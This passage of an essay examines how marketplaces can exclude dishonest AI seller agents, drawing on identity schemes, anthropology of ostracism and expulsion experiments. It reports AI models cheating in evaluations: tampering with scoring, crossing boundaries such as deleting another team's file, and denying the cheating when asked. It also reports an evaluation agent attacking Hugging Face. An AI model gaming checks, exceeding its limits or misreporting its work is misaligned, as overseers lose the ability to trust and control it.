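This assumes the marketplace always catches the seller. If it catches a false claim with probability *p*, the deposit has to be above 50 / *p* − 5. That is $95 if the marketplace catches half of all false claims and $495 if it catches one in ten. Delay also raises the required deposit. A seller that can make $50 from each of 20 buyers before the ban takes effect gains $1,000, so the deposit would have to exceed $995 even if detection were certain. Limiting how much a new account can sell would allow a smaller deposit.

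Honest sellers get the deposit back, but until then they can't use the money. At an interest rate of 10%, a deposit of $495 costs about $50 a year, which is trivial for a large firm but not for someone selling a few cases a month. The marketplace could reduce the deposit as a seller builds up a good record, because a banned seller loses that record too. It should still keep some of the deposit until buyers have had time to complain about the last sale, because a seller that plans to leave no longer cares about its record.

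### One operator with many names

An operator can also run many accounts at once. John Douceur of Microsoft Research called this a Sybil attack. If S's operator keeps ten spare accounts in good standing, it can move S's stock to one of them as soon as the marketplace bans S.

Sybil attacks also undermine the defences against false reports, because a low score penalises an agent only while it keeps the same account. Under EscRepVote, a rival whose false reports have cut its score to 0.13 can open a new account and start again at 2/3.

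Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined how a computer might tell whether identities on a network belong to different parties. The computer could set each identity a puzzle that takes up most of an ordinary machine's computing power. But an attacker with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten parties. If the puzzles don't all have to be solved at the same time, a single machine can solve them one after another and pose as any number of parties.

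Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can have them vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Tests of skill wouldn't stop AI agents either, since every copy of an agent can pass any test that the agent can.

The remaining option is a trusted authority that gives each party exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate the problem, but someone has to check in person or by hand that nobody gets two identities. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. The marketplace can keep this work manageable by checking its several hundred operators instead of their agents, which anyone can copy.

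### Which layer to exclude

S can easily evade a ban on its account, but banning its model would also remove 399 other sellers. Whether the wider ban is ever worthwhile depends on how well a seller's model predicts its conduct.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat in tests. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The test covered 25 scenarios, and cheating included tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

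A model's developer is a poor predictor of how often the model cheats. Gray Swan found that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ban on all of Google's models would exclude both despite this difference.

A model's score can justify checking its sellers more or less often, but it doesn't prove that any one of them has lied. The test measured how agents carry out tasks for a user, which may be a poor guide to how sellers describe phone cases to strangers. The score also can't reflect the effect of the prompt that S's operator wrote. Sellers whose model scores well still need checks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the five models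 the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

Suppose that 5% of the 400 sellers on S's model invent materials, compared with 1% of the other 600. Banning the model would remove 20 of the 26 dishonest sellers, along with 380 honest ones. The marketplace would do better to check listings from those 400 sellers five times as often. The marketplace also usually depends on operators to tell it which model they use, so a dishonest operator could evade the ban by naming a different one.

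If misbehaving sellers run on the same model but have many different operators, the marketplace could give the operators a deadline to switch models. Honest sellers would then keep their accounts and records. If the false claims come from S's operator, the marketplace should act against the operator. It should also remove the operator's eleven other sellers if they use the same prompt or if the operator would move the stock to them. A ban on the operator also covers any new copies of S, provided the marketplace can recognise who runs them.

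### Tying an agent to someone answerable

There are several ways to make an operator recognisable, and they differ in how far a ban reaches:

| What S has to provide | What a ban reaches | How the operator could return | Cost to honest operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name it chooses | One account | Open another account | Almost none |
| A deposit | One account and the money behind it | Pay again | Money they can't use |
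| A credential from its operator | Every agent with that operator's credentials | Use another company's identity | Managing the credentials |
| A pseudonym, one per operator | Every agent the operator runs in that market | Borrow someone's identity | One identity check |
| An entry in a public registry | Every agent registered to the same person or firm | Use a front company, or run agents unregistered | Registration and some loss of privacy |
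| The certificate of an "A-corp" | The company, its assets and the agents acting for it | Set up another under a different owner | Forming and running a company |

A delegated credential is a signed digital statement that a particular operator has authorised an agent to do specific things, often until a set date. If S's operator has to sign for every agent it runs, the marketplace can refuse all of them at once. This works only if the marketplace has checked who the operator is, because otherwise the operator can sign for new agents under another name.

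Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" and "thick" identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity separates the AI agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty applies to the agent that misbehaved. They cite Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) as an approach that could provide thin identity but not thick. Thin identity is enough to keep a banned operator out, but thick identity matters more if the marketplace wants the penalty to influence the agent's own choices.

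They propose to solve both with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. If S belonged to an A-corp, its copies would sell phone cases with permissions from the same company, and a court could take the company's money.

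Arbel and colleagues expect the thick identity to develop by itself. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager would have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and go out of business. But this is a long-run prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and in the short run a marketplace could face many badly run A-corps. Owners could also set up several A-corps, like shell companies, so a ban would have to apply to the owner as well.

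### Privacy, entry barriers and unregistered agents

Operators may have good reasons not to give their names. A small seller may not want competitors to know which products it is testing, and someone running a health support agent may want to protect the people who use it. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to enforce bans without revealing who anyone is. An intermediary gives each person only one pseudonym per market, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

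The intermediary doesn't have to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope and carbon paper. An operator writes its new pseudonym on a letter, seals the letter in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that the operator has never applied before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so the operator gets a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Cryptography can do the same with digital messages.

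With this system, the marketplace could ban S's operator for good without knowing who it is. But it couldn't sue the operator or fine it more than its deposit. A wrongly banned operator would also have no way to start again, so the marketplace would need stronger evidence before a permanent ban. The intermediary has to decide how broad a market each pseudonym covers. If one pseudonym covered every marketplace, a ban for false claims about phone cases could stop an operator from selling anything anywhere.

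Identity checks and company registration cost about the same for an operator with one agent as for one with a thousand. Strict rules could therefore favour large firms even if they apply equally to everyone. The marketplace could let small sellers choose between an identity check and a deposit with low sales limits.

Registration also does nothing about agents that don't register. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that links every AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, with a way to revoke the agent's authority. They list participants outside the system as one of its limits and warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could destabilise economies. Friedman and Resnick's model suggests that a system of once-in-a-lifetime identifiers can work without a law, because honest participants will want an identifier if everyone treats those without one as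 untrustworthy. The marketplace could similarly hold payments to unregistered sellers until buyers have checked their goods.

Some agents may have no operator to register. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage. A court could likewise seize an ownerless agent's money or halt its software, but only if the agent has what they call an address, a stable way to identify and reach it. A deposit partly meets this need for a marketplace, because the marketplace already holds the money when the agent misbehaves.

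Blycha and colleagues list Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and the technical standards OAuth 2.1 and SPIFFE among the tools available by late 2026 for identifying agents and managing their access. They also mention a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026, which keeps each agent in an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. These tools can help a company control its own agents, but they don't stop S's operator from coming back through another company. Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves depends on the agents or their operators complying. Blycha and colleagues' registry and the A-corp are still proposals. For now, a marketplace that wants its bans to hold has to rely mainly on its own operator checks, deposits and sales limits.

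## What ostracism achieved in human societies

Ostracism here means a group's refusal to deal with one of its members, temporarily or permanently. This is broader than the ancient Athenian practice of voting to send a man away for ten years. A marketplace with 1,000 sellers can ban agent S instantly and lose little. Small human groups had more to lose, because they hunted, traded and raised children with the people they wanted to punish. The best records suggest that these groups criticised wrongdoers all the time but rarely expelled them.

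### A hunter who cheated

In the 1950s, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Mbuti, foragers of the Ituri Forest in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *The Forest People* (1961), he describes how they hunted by setting a line of nets and driving animals towards it. One day a man called Cephu, who had caught nothing, slipped ahead and set his net in front of everyone else's, so that the first fleeing animals ran into it. Turnbull had never heard of anyone doing this.

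Back in camp, a youth who would normally have given Cephu his chair stayed sitting in it, and another man told Cephu that animals lie on the ground. Cephu said he had lost touch with the other hunters, then said he deserved a better place in the line anyway, since he was chief of his own band. A man called Manyalibo answered that a chief with his own band should take it and hunt somewhere else.

This was a serious threat, because Cephu's four or five families were too few to hunt well with nets. He apologised and offered to give up all the meat. The others searched his camp and took the meat, including what was in his wife's cooking pot. Later a relative quietly brought him some meat in mushroom sauce, and that night he was singing with everyone else.

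The threat of separation was enough. It's less clear that the threat reformed Cephu. Turnbull only predicted that he would be unlikely to try the trick again soon.

The Mbuti did drive one young man, Kelemoke, out of camp after catching him sleeping with his cousin, which they regarded as almost incest. Turnbull's companion expected him to die alone in the forest, but other young men secretly brought him food, and three days later he walked back into camp behind the returning hunters. Everyone ignored him until a small child, sent by her mother, handed him a bowl of food. Five years later he was married and one of the best-liked hunters.

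Turnbull never heard of a complete ostracism among the Mbuti. Shunning didn't last, he explained, because hunters needed one another. Ridicule was almost as effective and could go on for much longer. The website Peaceful Societies also calls ostracism among the Mbuti rare, and it describes a camp clown who defuses quarrels by drawing the mockery onto himself.

### What criticism led to among the Ju/'hoansi

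Turnbull describes a few memorable cases, which may not be typical. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) analyses notes on 308 Ju/'hoansi conversations from 1974 and 1996–97. The Ju/'hoansi live in the Kalahari, in Botswana and Namibia, and in the 1970s they got most of their food by hunting and gathering. Only 22 of the conversations included praise, while 171 included criticism of someone for breaking a norm. Wiessner followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months.

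| Outcome | Criticism by individuals | Criticism by groups of three or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 27 | 39 | 66 |
| Group opinion turned against the person | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Corrective action taken or considered | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| The person defended themselves | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 | 7 |
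| Refusal to share or interact | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ostracism followed in about 1% of cases, and criticism short of ostracism had modest results. Wiessner estimates that a third of the complaints with no visible response, or 22 cases, did change the person's behaviour. Together with another 22 cases of corrective action, this suggests that about a quarter of all criticism led to some improvement. The true share could be lower, since some people only considered making amends, or higher, since others may have changed later, after group opinion turned against them.

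Groups usually responded gently at first. Two men who kept showing off faced jokes, then several days of harsh criticism when they didn't stop. One left for a few weeks after others refused to share meat with him, and the other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared it widely.

In two thirds of the cases where a group criticised someone, at least one person present did not join in. Some stayed out of loyalty or disagreement, and some wanted to make sure the person had enough support to remain in the group. Losing a member could mean losing a hunter, a childminder or a link to relatives elsewhere who would help in a bad year. Wiessner never saw anyone punished for refusing to join in.

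Wiessner also describes four cases in which people left under pressure. A hunter suspected of incest moved with his family to nearby hills, where relatives kept visiting him, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again. A group of families who had fallen out with their host village settled 9 kilometres away and then got on well with it. Two women left after their relationships with men from other ethnic groups angered people. Both died after leaving, though one village later welcomed back the widower and children. Expulsion ended these conflicts for the groups, but only the hunter clearly returned in good standing.

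False accusations occurred among the Ju/'hoansi too. By their own account, 6% of criticisms came from pure jealousy, and other people eventually told those critics to be quiet. These people had often known both parties for years, so they had a better basis for judging than a marketplace has when one seller reports another.

### Harsher punishments and gaps in the record

Some groups were less patient. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who compared foraging bands and tribes, describes sanctions that range from gossip and ridicule through shunning and expulsion to killing. He argues that even the smallest band could kill a member who seriously misbehaved. Killing is pure incapacitation, which protects the group without reforming anyone. In *The moral consequences of social selection*, Boehm adds that bullies, thieves and cheats also lose out because people don't choose them as partners.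 This resembles showing S to fewer buyers without banning it.

*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) examined how 131 mostly non-industrial societies punished adultery, rape, food theft, cowardice in war and breaches of religious rules, using one ethnography for each society. Physical punishment appeared in 38% of the ethnographies, fines or other material penalties in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%.

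Reputational punishment was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that didn't store food. Material penalties were more common in societies that did store food, perhaps because there was more to take. So the mild measures used by the Mbuti and Ju/'hoansi may reflect how foragers live, and shouldn't be treated as typical of all small societies.

The survey can't show how common expulsion was, because Garfield and colleagues did not count it separately. They do mention one village, Tenganan in Bali, that permanently expelled anyone who married an outsider or broke a taboo. The exiles built their own small village just outside the main gate.

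The percentages also miss a lot of punishment. The document for the !Kung, another name for the Ju/'hoansi, had no evidence of any of the four types, even though Wiessner recorded 171 cases of criticism among them. This is partly because the survey covered only five offences. Garfield and colleagues also found more evidence in longer documents, and they note that ethnographers may never hear the gossip that damages someone's reputation.

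A newer survey by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, drew on 843 documents from 60 societies. It found evidence that people other than the victim punished offenders in about 94% of the societies, and that victims themselves did so in 67%. Community enforcement therefore seems nearly universal, even if expulsion isn't. But neither survey measured whether punishment changed anyone's behaviour.

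The detailed accounts also have weaknesses. According to Science News' *The Forager King*, Turnbull saw the Mbuti as representing the best features of humanity. Blycha and colleagues cite criticism that he idealised them and understated how much they depended on neighbouring farmers. If Cephu could have turned to those farmers, the threat to send him away was less severe than Turnbull's story suggests. Wiessner did not choose conversations at random, and several could concern the same offence. Anthropologists also live with the people who stayed, so they can easily lose track of those who left.

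### Outlawry in medieval Iceland

From about 930 to 1262, Iceland had laws and courts but no king, army or police. Its courts could impose lesser or full outlawry. A lesser outlaw lost his property and had to spend three years abroad. He had a limited time to find a ship, and the law protected him in certain places while he waited. If he failed to leave in time, he became a full outlaw. If he served the three years, he could come home with his rights restored.

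Icelandic law gave a full outlaw no protection. Anyone could kill him without penalty, and it was an offence to feed him, shelter him or help him leave the country. The Ju/'hoansi, by contrast, let relatives go on visiting the exiled hunter.

The side that won the case had to enforce the sentence itself, so enforcement depended heavily on how many supporters each side had. The hero of *Grettir's Saga* survives as an outlaw for nearly twenty years, partly by robbing farmers and partly because people take him in. His enemies recruit other outlaws to kill him, promising to get their sentences lifted in return. The saga was written centuries after the events, so it is better evidence of how Icelanders imagined outlawry than of how often it worked. It still illustrates two plausible weaknesses of a total ban: some people will ignore it, and an outlaw with no lawful way to live has little reason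 to stop offending.

Lesser outlawry probably took less force to carry out. The outlaw could regain his position by leaving, and staying would make things much worse.

### Merchants who refused to hire cheats

Medieval merchants faced a problem closer to the one in online marketplaces, because they dealt with people they couldn't watch. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean and relied on representatives in distant ports to sell them. A merchant in Egypt couldn't check what price his representative in Sicily had got.

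The economist Avner Greif studied letters from these traders preserved in a Cairo synagogue. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members all refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them until the cheat paid compensation. In about 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, a representative in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the trader.

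In Greif's explanation, a merchant in Sicily has a selfish reason to join a boycott of a representative who cheated someone else, because a representative with a clean record is cheaper to hire. A merchant has to pay a representative enough that keeping the job is worth more than stealing. An honest representative can expect more work from the group in future, so he has a lot to lose by stealing. A known cheat has already lost most of that future work, so he would need higher pay to stay honest.

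Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected Greif's account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012). They argued that none of his examples showed that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. They held that reputation worked alongside the law for the Maghribi traders, much as it did for other merchants. Greif replied the same year that they had misread the documents and relied on unrepresentative examples. He said that most of the court business they cited consisted of legally required procedures that had nothing to do with dishonest representatives.

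Both sides of the debate over the Maghribi traders agree that a reputation for cheating was bad for business. They disagree about whether the whole group acted together and whether it could have managed without courts. Because these questions are unresolved, the case is weak evidence that exclusion can replace a legal system.

The evidence is better for New York's diamond dealers, whom the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein could interview for *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators instead of going to court. The arbitrators kept their decisions secret as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, the club made the unpaid debt public and told diamond exchanges in other countries, which made it very hard for him to trade. So a dealer who lost a case could keep his reputation by paying. Ordinary courts could also enforce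 the arbitrators' decisions, so the club didn't rely on exclusion alone.

### When the threat is serious

Exclusion was a serious threat to Cephu and the diamond dealers because they depended on the group, other members knew what they had done, and they had few good alternatives. For someone who earns money through a group, the loss from exclusion is roughly

loss = *q* × (*v* − *o*) × *m*

where *v* is what the person earns in the group each month, *o* is what they could earn elsewhere with the same effort, *q* is the share of their business in the group that they lose, and *m* is the number of months.

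A trader who earns $1,000 a month in the group and could earn $200 elsewhere loses $4,800 if everyone refuses to deal with him for six months. If only the partner he cheated refuses, and that partner provides a tenth of his business, he loses $480. If he could earn $900 elsewhere, complete exclusion for six months costs him only $600.

In this formula, a way back only reduces the penalty, by lowering *m*. But it also gives the excluded person a reason to put things right, which a permanent ban does not. Cephu gave up the meat because that ended the matter, and Abun ben Zedaka paid compensation because merchants would then deal with him again. This incentive may be worth more to a group than the extra deterrence of a permanent ban, at least if the group still needs the person.

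These conditions come from a small number of cases, recorded partly because they were striking. The cases also don't isolate the effect of each condition, which laboratory games about expulsion try to do. Wiessner warns that the informal methods of the Ju/'hoansi would not be enough in a larger society where people move around less. These methods were already failing among the Ju/'hoansi. Between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol spread and life changed rapidly, killings rose enormously and offenders faced few consequences because punishing them had become too great a burden.

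### The same conditions in a marketplace of agents

S doesn't need food or company, but its operator may need the marketplace. An operator that makes most of its sales there has a lot to lose from a suspension, while one trying out a throwaway seller in twenty markets has very little. The Mbuti needed their hunters, which gave them a reason to end Cephu's punishment early and take him back. A marketplace with 999 other sellers hardly needs S, so it has much less reason to be careful or forgiving and needs rules that require it to be both.

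Sharing information between platforms is harder, because each platform has to know whose agent was involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but the attack traffic offered no standard way to identify the company responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in an evaluation it was running. The evaluation had produced the attack, but this became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

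The paper explains that a platform sees an agent's actions and accounts, while the company providing the model usually holds the evidence that identifies its operator. This makes the operator as hard to trace as a human attacker. A warning to a second marketplace that S lied about phone cases is therefore of little use unless it also identifies S's operator. A false warning could also shut an honest operator out of several markets at once, with no neighbours who know the accuser's motives and can dispute the claim.

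Agents differ most from Cephu in their outside options. A banned S may earn nearly as much in a rival marketplace, or come back under a new account. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that returns with fresh credentials to a "phoenix company", which an owner sets up to continue an old company's business without its liabilities. Identity checks and deposits can make S's exclusion more like Cephu's, but only on platforms that use them.

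A marketplace can easily offer S a way back by telling its operator to refund the buyers, repair S and pass a test. But it shouldn't copy the fixed term of lesser outlawry. Three days in the forest may have taught Kelemoke something, but S's return should depend on evidence of a repair, not on how long it has been suspended.

### Trying Cephu's punishment on agents

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed borrowing methods of control from older legal traditions, including the one the Mbuti used on Cephu. An agent that sees another agent break a rule would report the breach. Once someone had verified it, every agent dealing with the offender would restrict those dealings in proportion to the breach and restore them after the offender had made amends. In the case of S, buyers' agents could stop placing large orders until S's operator corrects the listings and refunds the buyers.

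Blycha and colleagues are also interested in the youth who kept his chair instead of giving it to Cephu. In Cephu's camp, even people of the lowest standing could show their disapproval of an experienced hunter. Among agents, the equivalent might be a subordinate agent that refuses a request from the agent directing it, or records its disapproval. The researchers think language models may respond to such signals because the models learned from human text, but say the effect on agents' later conduct is unknown. They propose to test it in simulations that would also measure how often agents file false reports or collude.

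Restricting S's dealings would limit the harm it can do whether or not S responds to disapproval. There is much less reason to expect disapproval alone to work. In the simulated town, Anchor kept offending despite dozens of sanctions. S might respond differently, because Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict. But S may not remember the disapproval, whereas Cephu had to live with the people who had laughed at him.

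## Expulsion and readmission in experiments and online communities

Cephu gave up his meat after the other hunters threatened to send him away, but nobody knows what he would have done without the threat. In a laboratory, researchers can let some groups expel members, forbid it in others and compare how the groups behave. They usually do this with a public goods game, like the one that seven language-model agents played in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

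### How the public goods game works

Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens. The researchers double whatever the players put into a shared pool and divide it equally among all four, so each token returns only half a token to the player who gave it.

| What the players do | Each contributor earns | Each player who gives nothing earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 40 | – |
| Three give 20 and one gives nothing | 30 | 50 |
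| Nobody gives anything | – | 20 |

Honest listings are like contributions to the pool because they build buyers' trust, which helps every seller. Agent S uses up some of that trust each time it invents a material.

If the three contributors in the table expelled the free rider, they would earn 40 each instead of 30, because they would share the doubled pool among three. But in two early experiments on expulsion, the return each member got from a token stayed the same regardless of how many players were left. Removing someone who gave nothing could therefore help contributors only by changing how the remaining players behaved, which makes these experiments a good test of the threat of expulsion.

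### Voting players out for good

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), students played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar contributed to a shared pool paid each member 20 cents. After every round except the last, players saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved to a second group for the remaining rounds. Players there received half as much money, and most soon stopped contributing because the second group was never big enough for contributions to pay off.

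When players couldn't expel anyone, contributions fell from 67% of their money in the first round to 8% in the last. The same people then played with expulsion, and contributions rose from 83% to 98% by the twelfth round. Other groups had expulsion from the start, and they also contributed heavily without first playing the game without it. Their contributions began at 87% and stayed above 90% for most of the game. When these groups played again, every remaining member gave everything in rounds 10 to 13.

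These groups expelled few people. Those that had played the ordinary game first expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members, though another figure in the paper implies 3. The other groups averaged 2.25 expulsions in their first game and 1.25 in their second. Many low contributors received a few votes, gave more in the next round and stayed. Even counting the expelled players, average earnings were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it.

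In the final round, when players could no longer vote to expel anyone, contributions dropped sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that players had contributed mainly because they feared expulsion, and that relying on this threat kept them from learning to trust each other. A marketplace that stops checking sellers after a fixed date could see a similar drop in cooperation.

Voting also cost a little money if the expulsion succeeded. Players who cared only about their own earnings, and knew that everyone else did too, would never have voted, so the threat of expulsion would have been empty. People did vote, but language models have often avoided paying to punish others in similar games, so a marketplace can't assume that its sellers' agents would make the threat credible.

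*Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) tested a harsher form of expulsion. The 96 students played in groups of six, with ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten with expulsion, in either order. Each player received 10 tokens a round, and each token in the pool paid 0.6 tokens to every member. An expelled player kept receiving 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

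If five players gave everything and the sixth gave nothing, the five earned 30 tokens each and the free rider earned 40. Expelling the free rider cut that player's earnings to 10 and left the others' earnings unchanged. But if the sixth player had been giving half, expulsion would have cost each of the others 3 tokens per round. The players still expelled 33 of the 96 participants, 16 of them in the first two rounds.

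The players who stayed gave more than 80% of their tokens after the early rounds. The average was still around 70% when expelled players were counted as giving nothing. The effect on earnings was positive but less certain, because it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when whole groups were compared. The published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), describes the effect as positive but no longer as significant.

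### How long to exclude someone

Neither experiment let expelled players return to their group. Solda and Villeval (2017), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, varied how long expelled players had to wait before returning. Their 208 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds, taking units from a shared pool rather than paying into one. The pool held 20 units per active member, and each player could take up to 20. Every unit left in the pool paid 0.4 units to each active member. With all four active, players earned 32 units each if nobody took anything and 20 each if everyone took the maximum.

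Two votes were enough to exclude a player, who then earned 10 units a round until returning. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others. In a third set, players voted on the length, up to three rounds.

| Type of exclusion | Average taken, out of 20 | Returning players who voted to exclude everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | – |
| Always one round | 10.1 | 43% |
| Always three rounds | 5.0 | 27% |
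| Length chosen by vote | 7.3 | 8% after one round, 50% after two, 46% after three |

The averages cover rounds with at least three active members. With only two, leaving a unit in the pool returns just 0.8 units to the group, so the group gains nothing by cooperating. Players still in the group earned more and excluded players earned less, and average earnings across all players were about the same with exclusion as without. Groups with exclusion were down to two or fewer members about a quarter of the time, which helps explain why their average earnings weren't higher.

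Returning players took about 5 units less than they had in the round that led to their exclusion, after allowing for changes among players who had stayed. When the length of exclusion was fixed, players excluded for three rounds took less on their return than those excluded for one. When groups chose the length, players excluded for longer took more. Groups tended to choose longer exclusions for persistent free riders, so this doesn't show that the longer exclusions backfired.

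The desire for revenge also depended on whether the group could choose the length of the exclusion. After a one-round exclusion, 43% of returning players voted to exclude everyone else if one round was the only option, compared with 8% if the group could have chosen three. Solda and Villeval think that players took a short exclusion as a sign of forgiveness when a longer one was available. That's plausible, but groups also chose whom to treat leniently, and those players may have been less vengeful to begin with. Assigning the lengths at random would help settle this.

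S's operator might feel forgiven, though S probably won't. If a marketplace suspends S for a week when its rules allow a month, it can easily tell the operator that the suspension could have been longer.

### Do excluded players reform?

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied a setting closer to a marketplace, where partners keep changing. Their 216 participants played in groups of four. Each player had 10 points to contribute to a shared pool, which the researchers doubled. After every round, each player joined three new partners. In one version, players could first send a note about someone to that person's next partners. In another, the new partners could also vote, after reading the notes, to exclude the person for one round, during which the person earned nothing.

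Over six rounds, participants gave an average of 17.5 of their 60 points in the basic game, 29.8 with notes and 42.9 with notes and exclusion. Contributions fell over time in the first two versions and rose in the third. Exclusion reduced earnings at first because smaller groups earned less, so a three-round experiment would have made it look unprofitable, but by the last round, the groups that could exclude members earned the most.

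Excluded players gave 2.86 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it. Players who hadn't been excluded gave only 0.26 points more over the same period. This suggests that exclusion improved behaviour, but some of the difference could be chance, because players are most likely to be excluded after an unusually selfish round and their next round would probably be less selfish anyway.

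A suspended seller can also seem to improve when nothing about it has changed. Suppose a seller makes two false claims in a typical month, but the marketplace suspends it after a month with five. If it makes two in the month after it returns, it has only gone back to its usual rate. It would be fairer to compare it with sellers that also made five false claims in a month but weren't suspended.

*Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021) shows more clearly who returns and how much they change. Teams of four divided 10 tokens each round between producing and stealing from each other, and could vote to exclude a member for one round. In the main version, two members of each team were less productive than the other two and so had more to gain from stealing.

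Among the more productive players, those who had just returned from exclusion spent 3.5 tokens on theft, compared with 2.5 for those who hadn't been away. Among the less productive, the figures were 5.2 and 3.6. But most of the excluded players had been thieves before their exclusion, and returning players spent about 1.1 tokens less on theft than they had before, after allowing for other changes in the game. A marketplace that looked only at the averages might mistakenly conclude that exclusion makes people worse.

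This larger estimate may also be partly due to luck, for the same reason as in the note-sending game. Another comparison, which accounts for each player's average theft in all earlier rounds, gives a reduction of about 0.4 tokens. Exclusion seems to have reformed these players a little, but not enough to make them as honest as the rest.

Returning also caused conflict. Players who came back voted more often to exclude others. Their teammates were also more likely to exclude them again than to exclude other players with similar records, although the teammates didn't steal more from returning players. If buyers or other sellers are similarly suspicious of S after a successful repair, its operator benefits less from repairing it.

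### Blocked editors and removed posts

Unlike students in a laboratory game, who have to stay until it ends, people on a website can leave. Wikipedia administrators can temporarily block editors who break the rules. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) examined what editors did after their first block expired. Some followed the rules, some broke them again and some left Wikipedia. What editors did was related to their characteristics and to whether they considered the block fair.

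This doesn't prove that a fairer process would bring more editors back. Some may have objected because an administrator made a mistake, and others because they rejected the rule itself. A better explanation or an appeal could help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Because blocked users can leave, it is also easy to overestimate how well a block works. Suppose a marketplace suspends 100 sellers. Sixty never return, and ten of the 40 that do return cheat again. The 30 that behave well are 75% of the returning sellers but only 30% of those suspended. Even those 30 may not have reformed, since the worst cheats may have been the ones that left.

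A marketplace that suspends sellers for false listings should count sellers who leave separately from those who reform, because honest sellers may leave after a mistaken suspension. It should also check whether the cheats who left have returned under other names. Apart from these two problems, whether bad sellers reform or leave may not matter to a marketplace that only wants fewer false listings.

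Moderators can also explain why they removed a post. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Explaining removals was associated with lower odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so a marketplace could probably automate them cheaply.

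However, the study was not an experiment. Moderators may have written more explanations for people who seemed willing to learn, or in communities that were better run in other ways. S may have lost the explanation by its next session, so the marketplace should also send it to S's operator, along with the listing, the product record and the rule that S broke. The operator can then change the instructions.

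### Agents that learn from rewards

People bring habits of cooperation and fairness to these games. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) studied simple software agents that started without these habits. Two agents met repeatedly and could cooperate or cheat. Each earned 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both cheated. If only one cheated, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. The agents learned by trial and error over 200,000 short games. In some versions, either agent could disconnect from the other, and both earned nothing while disconnected.

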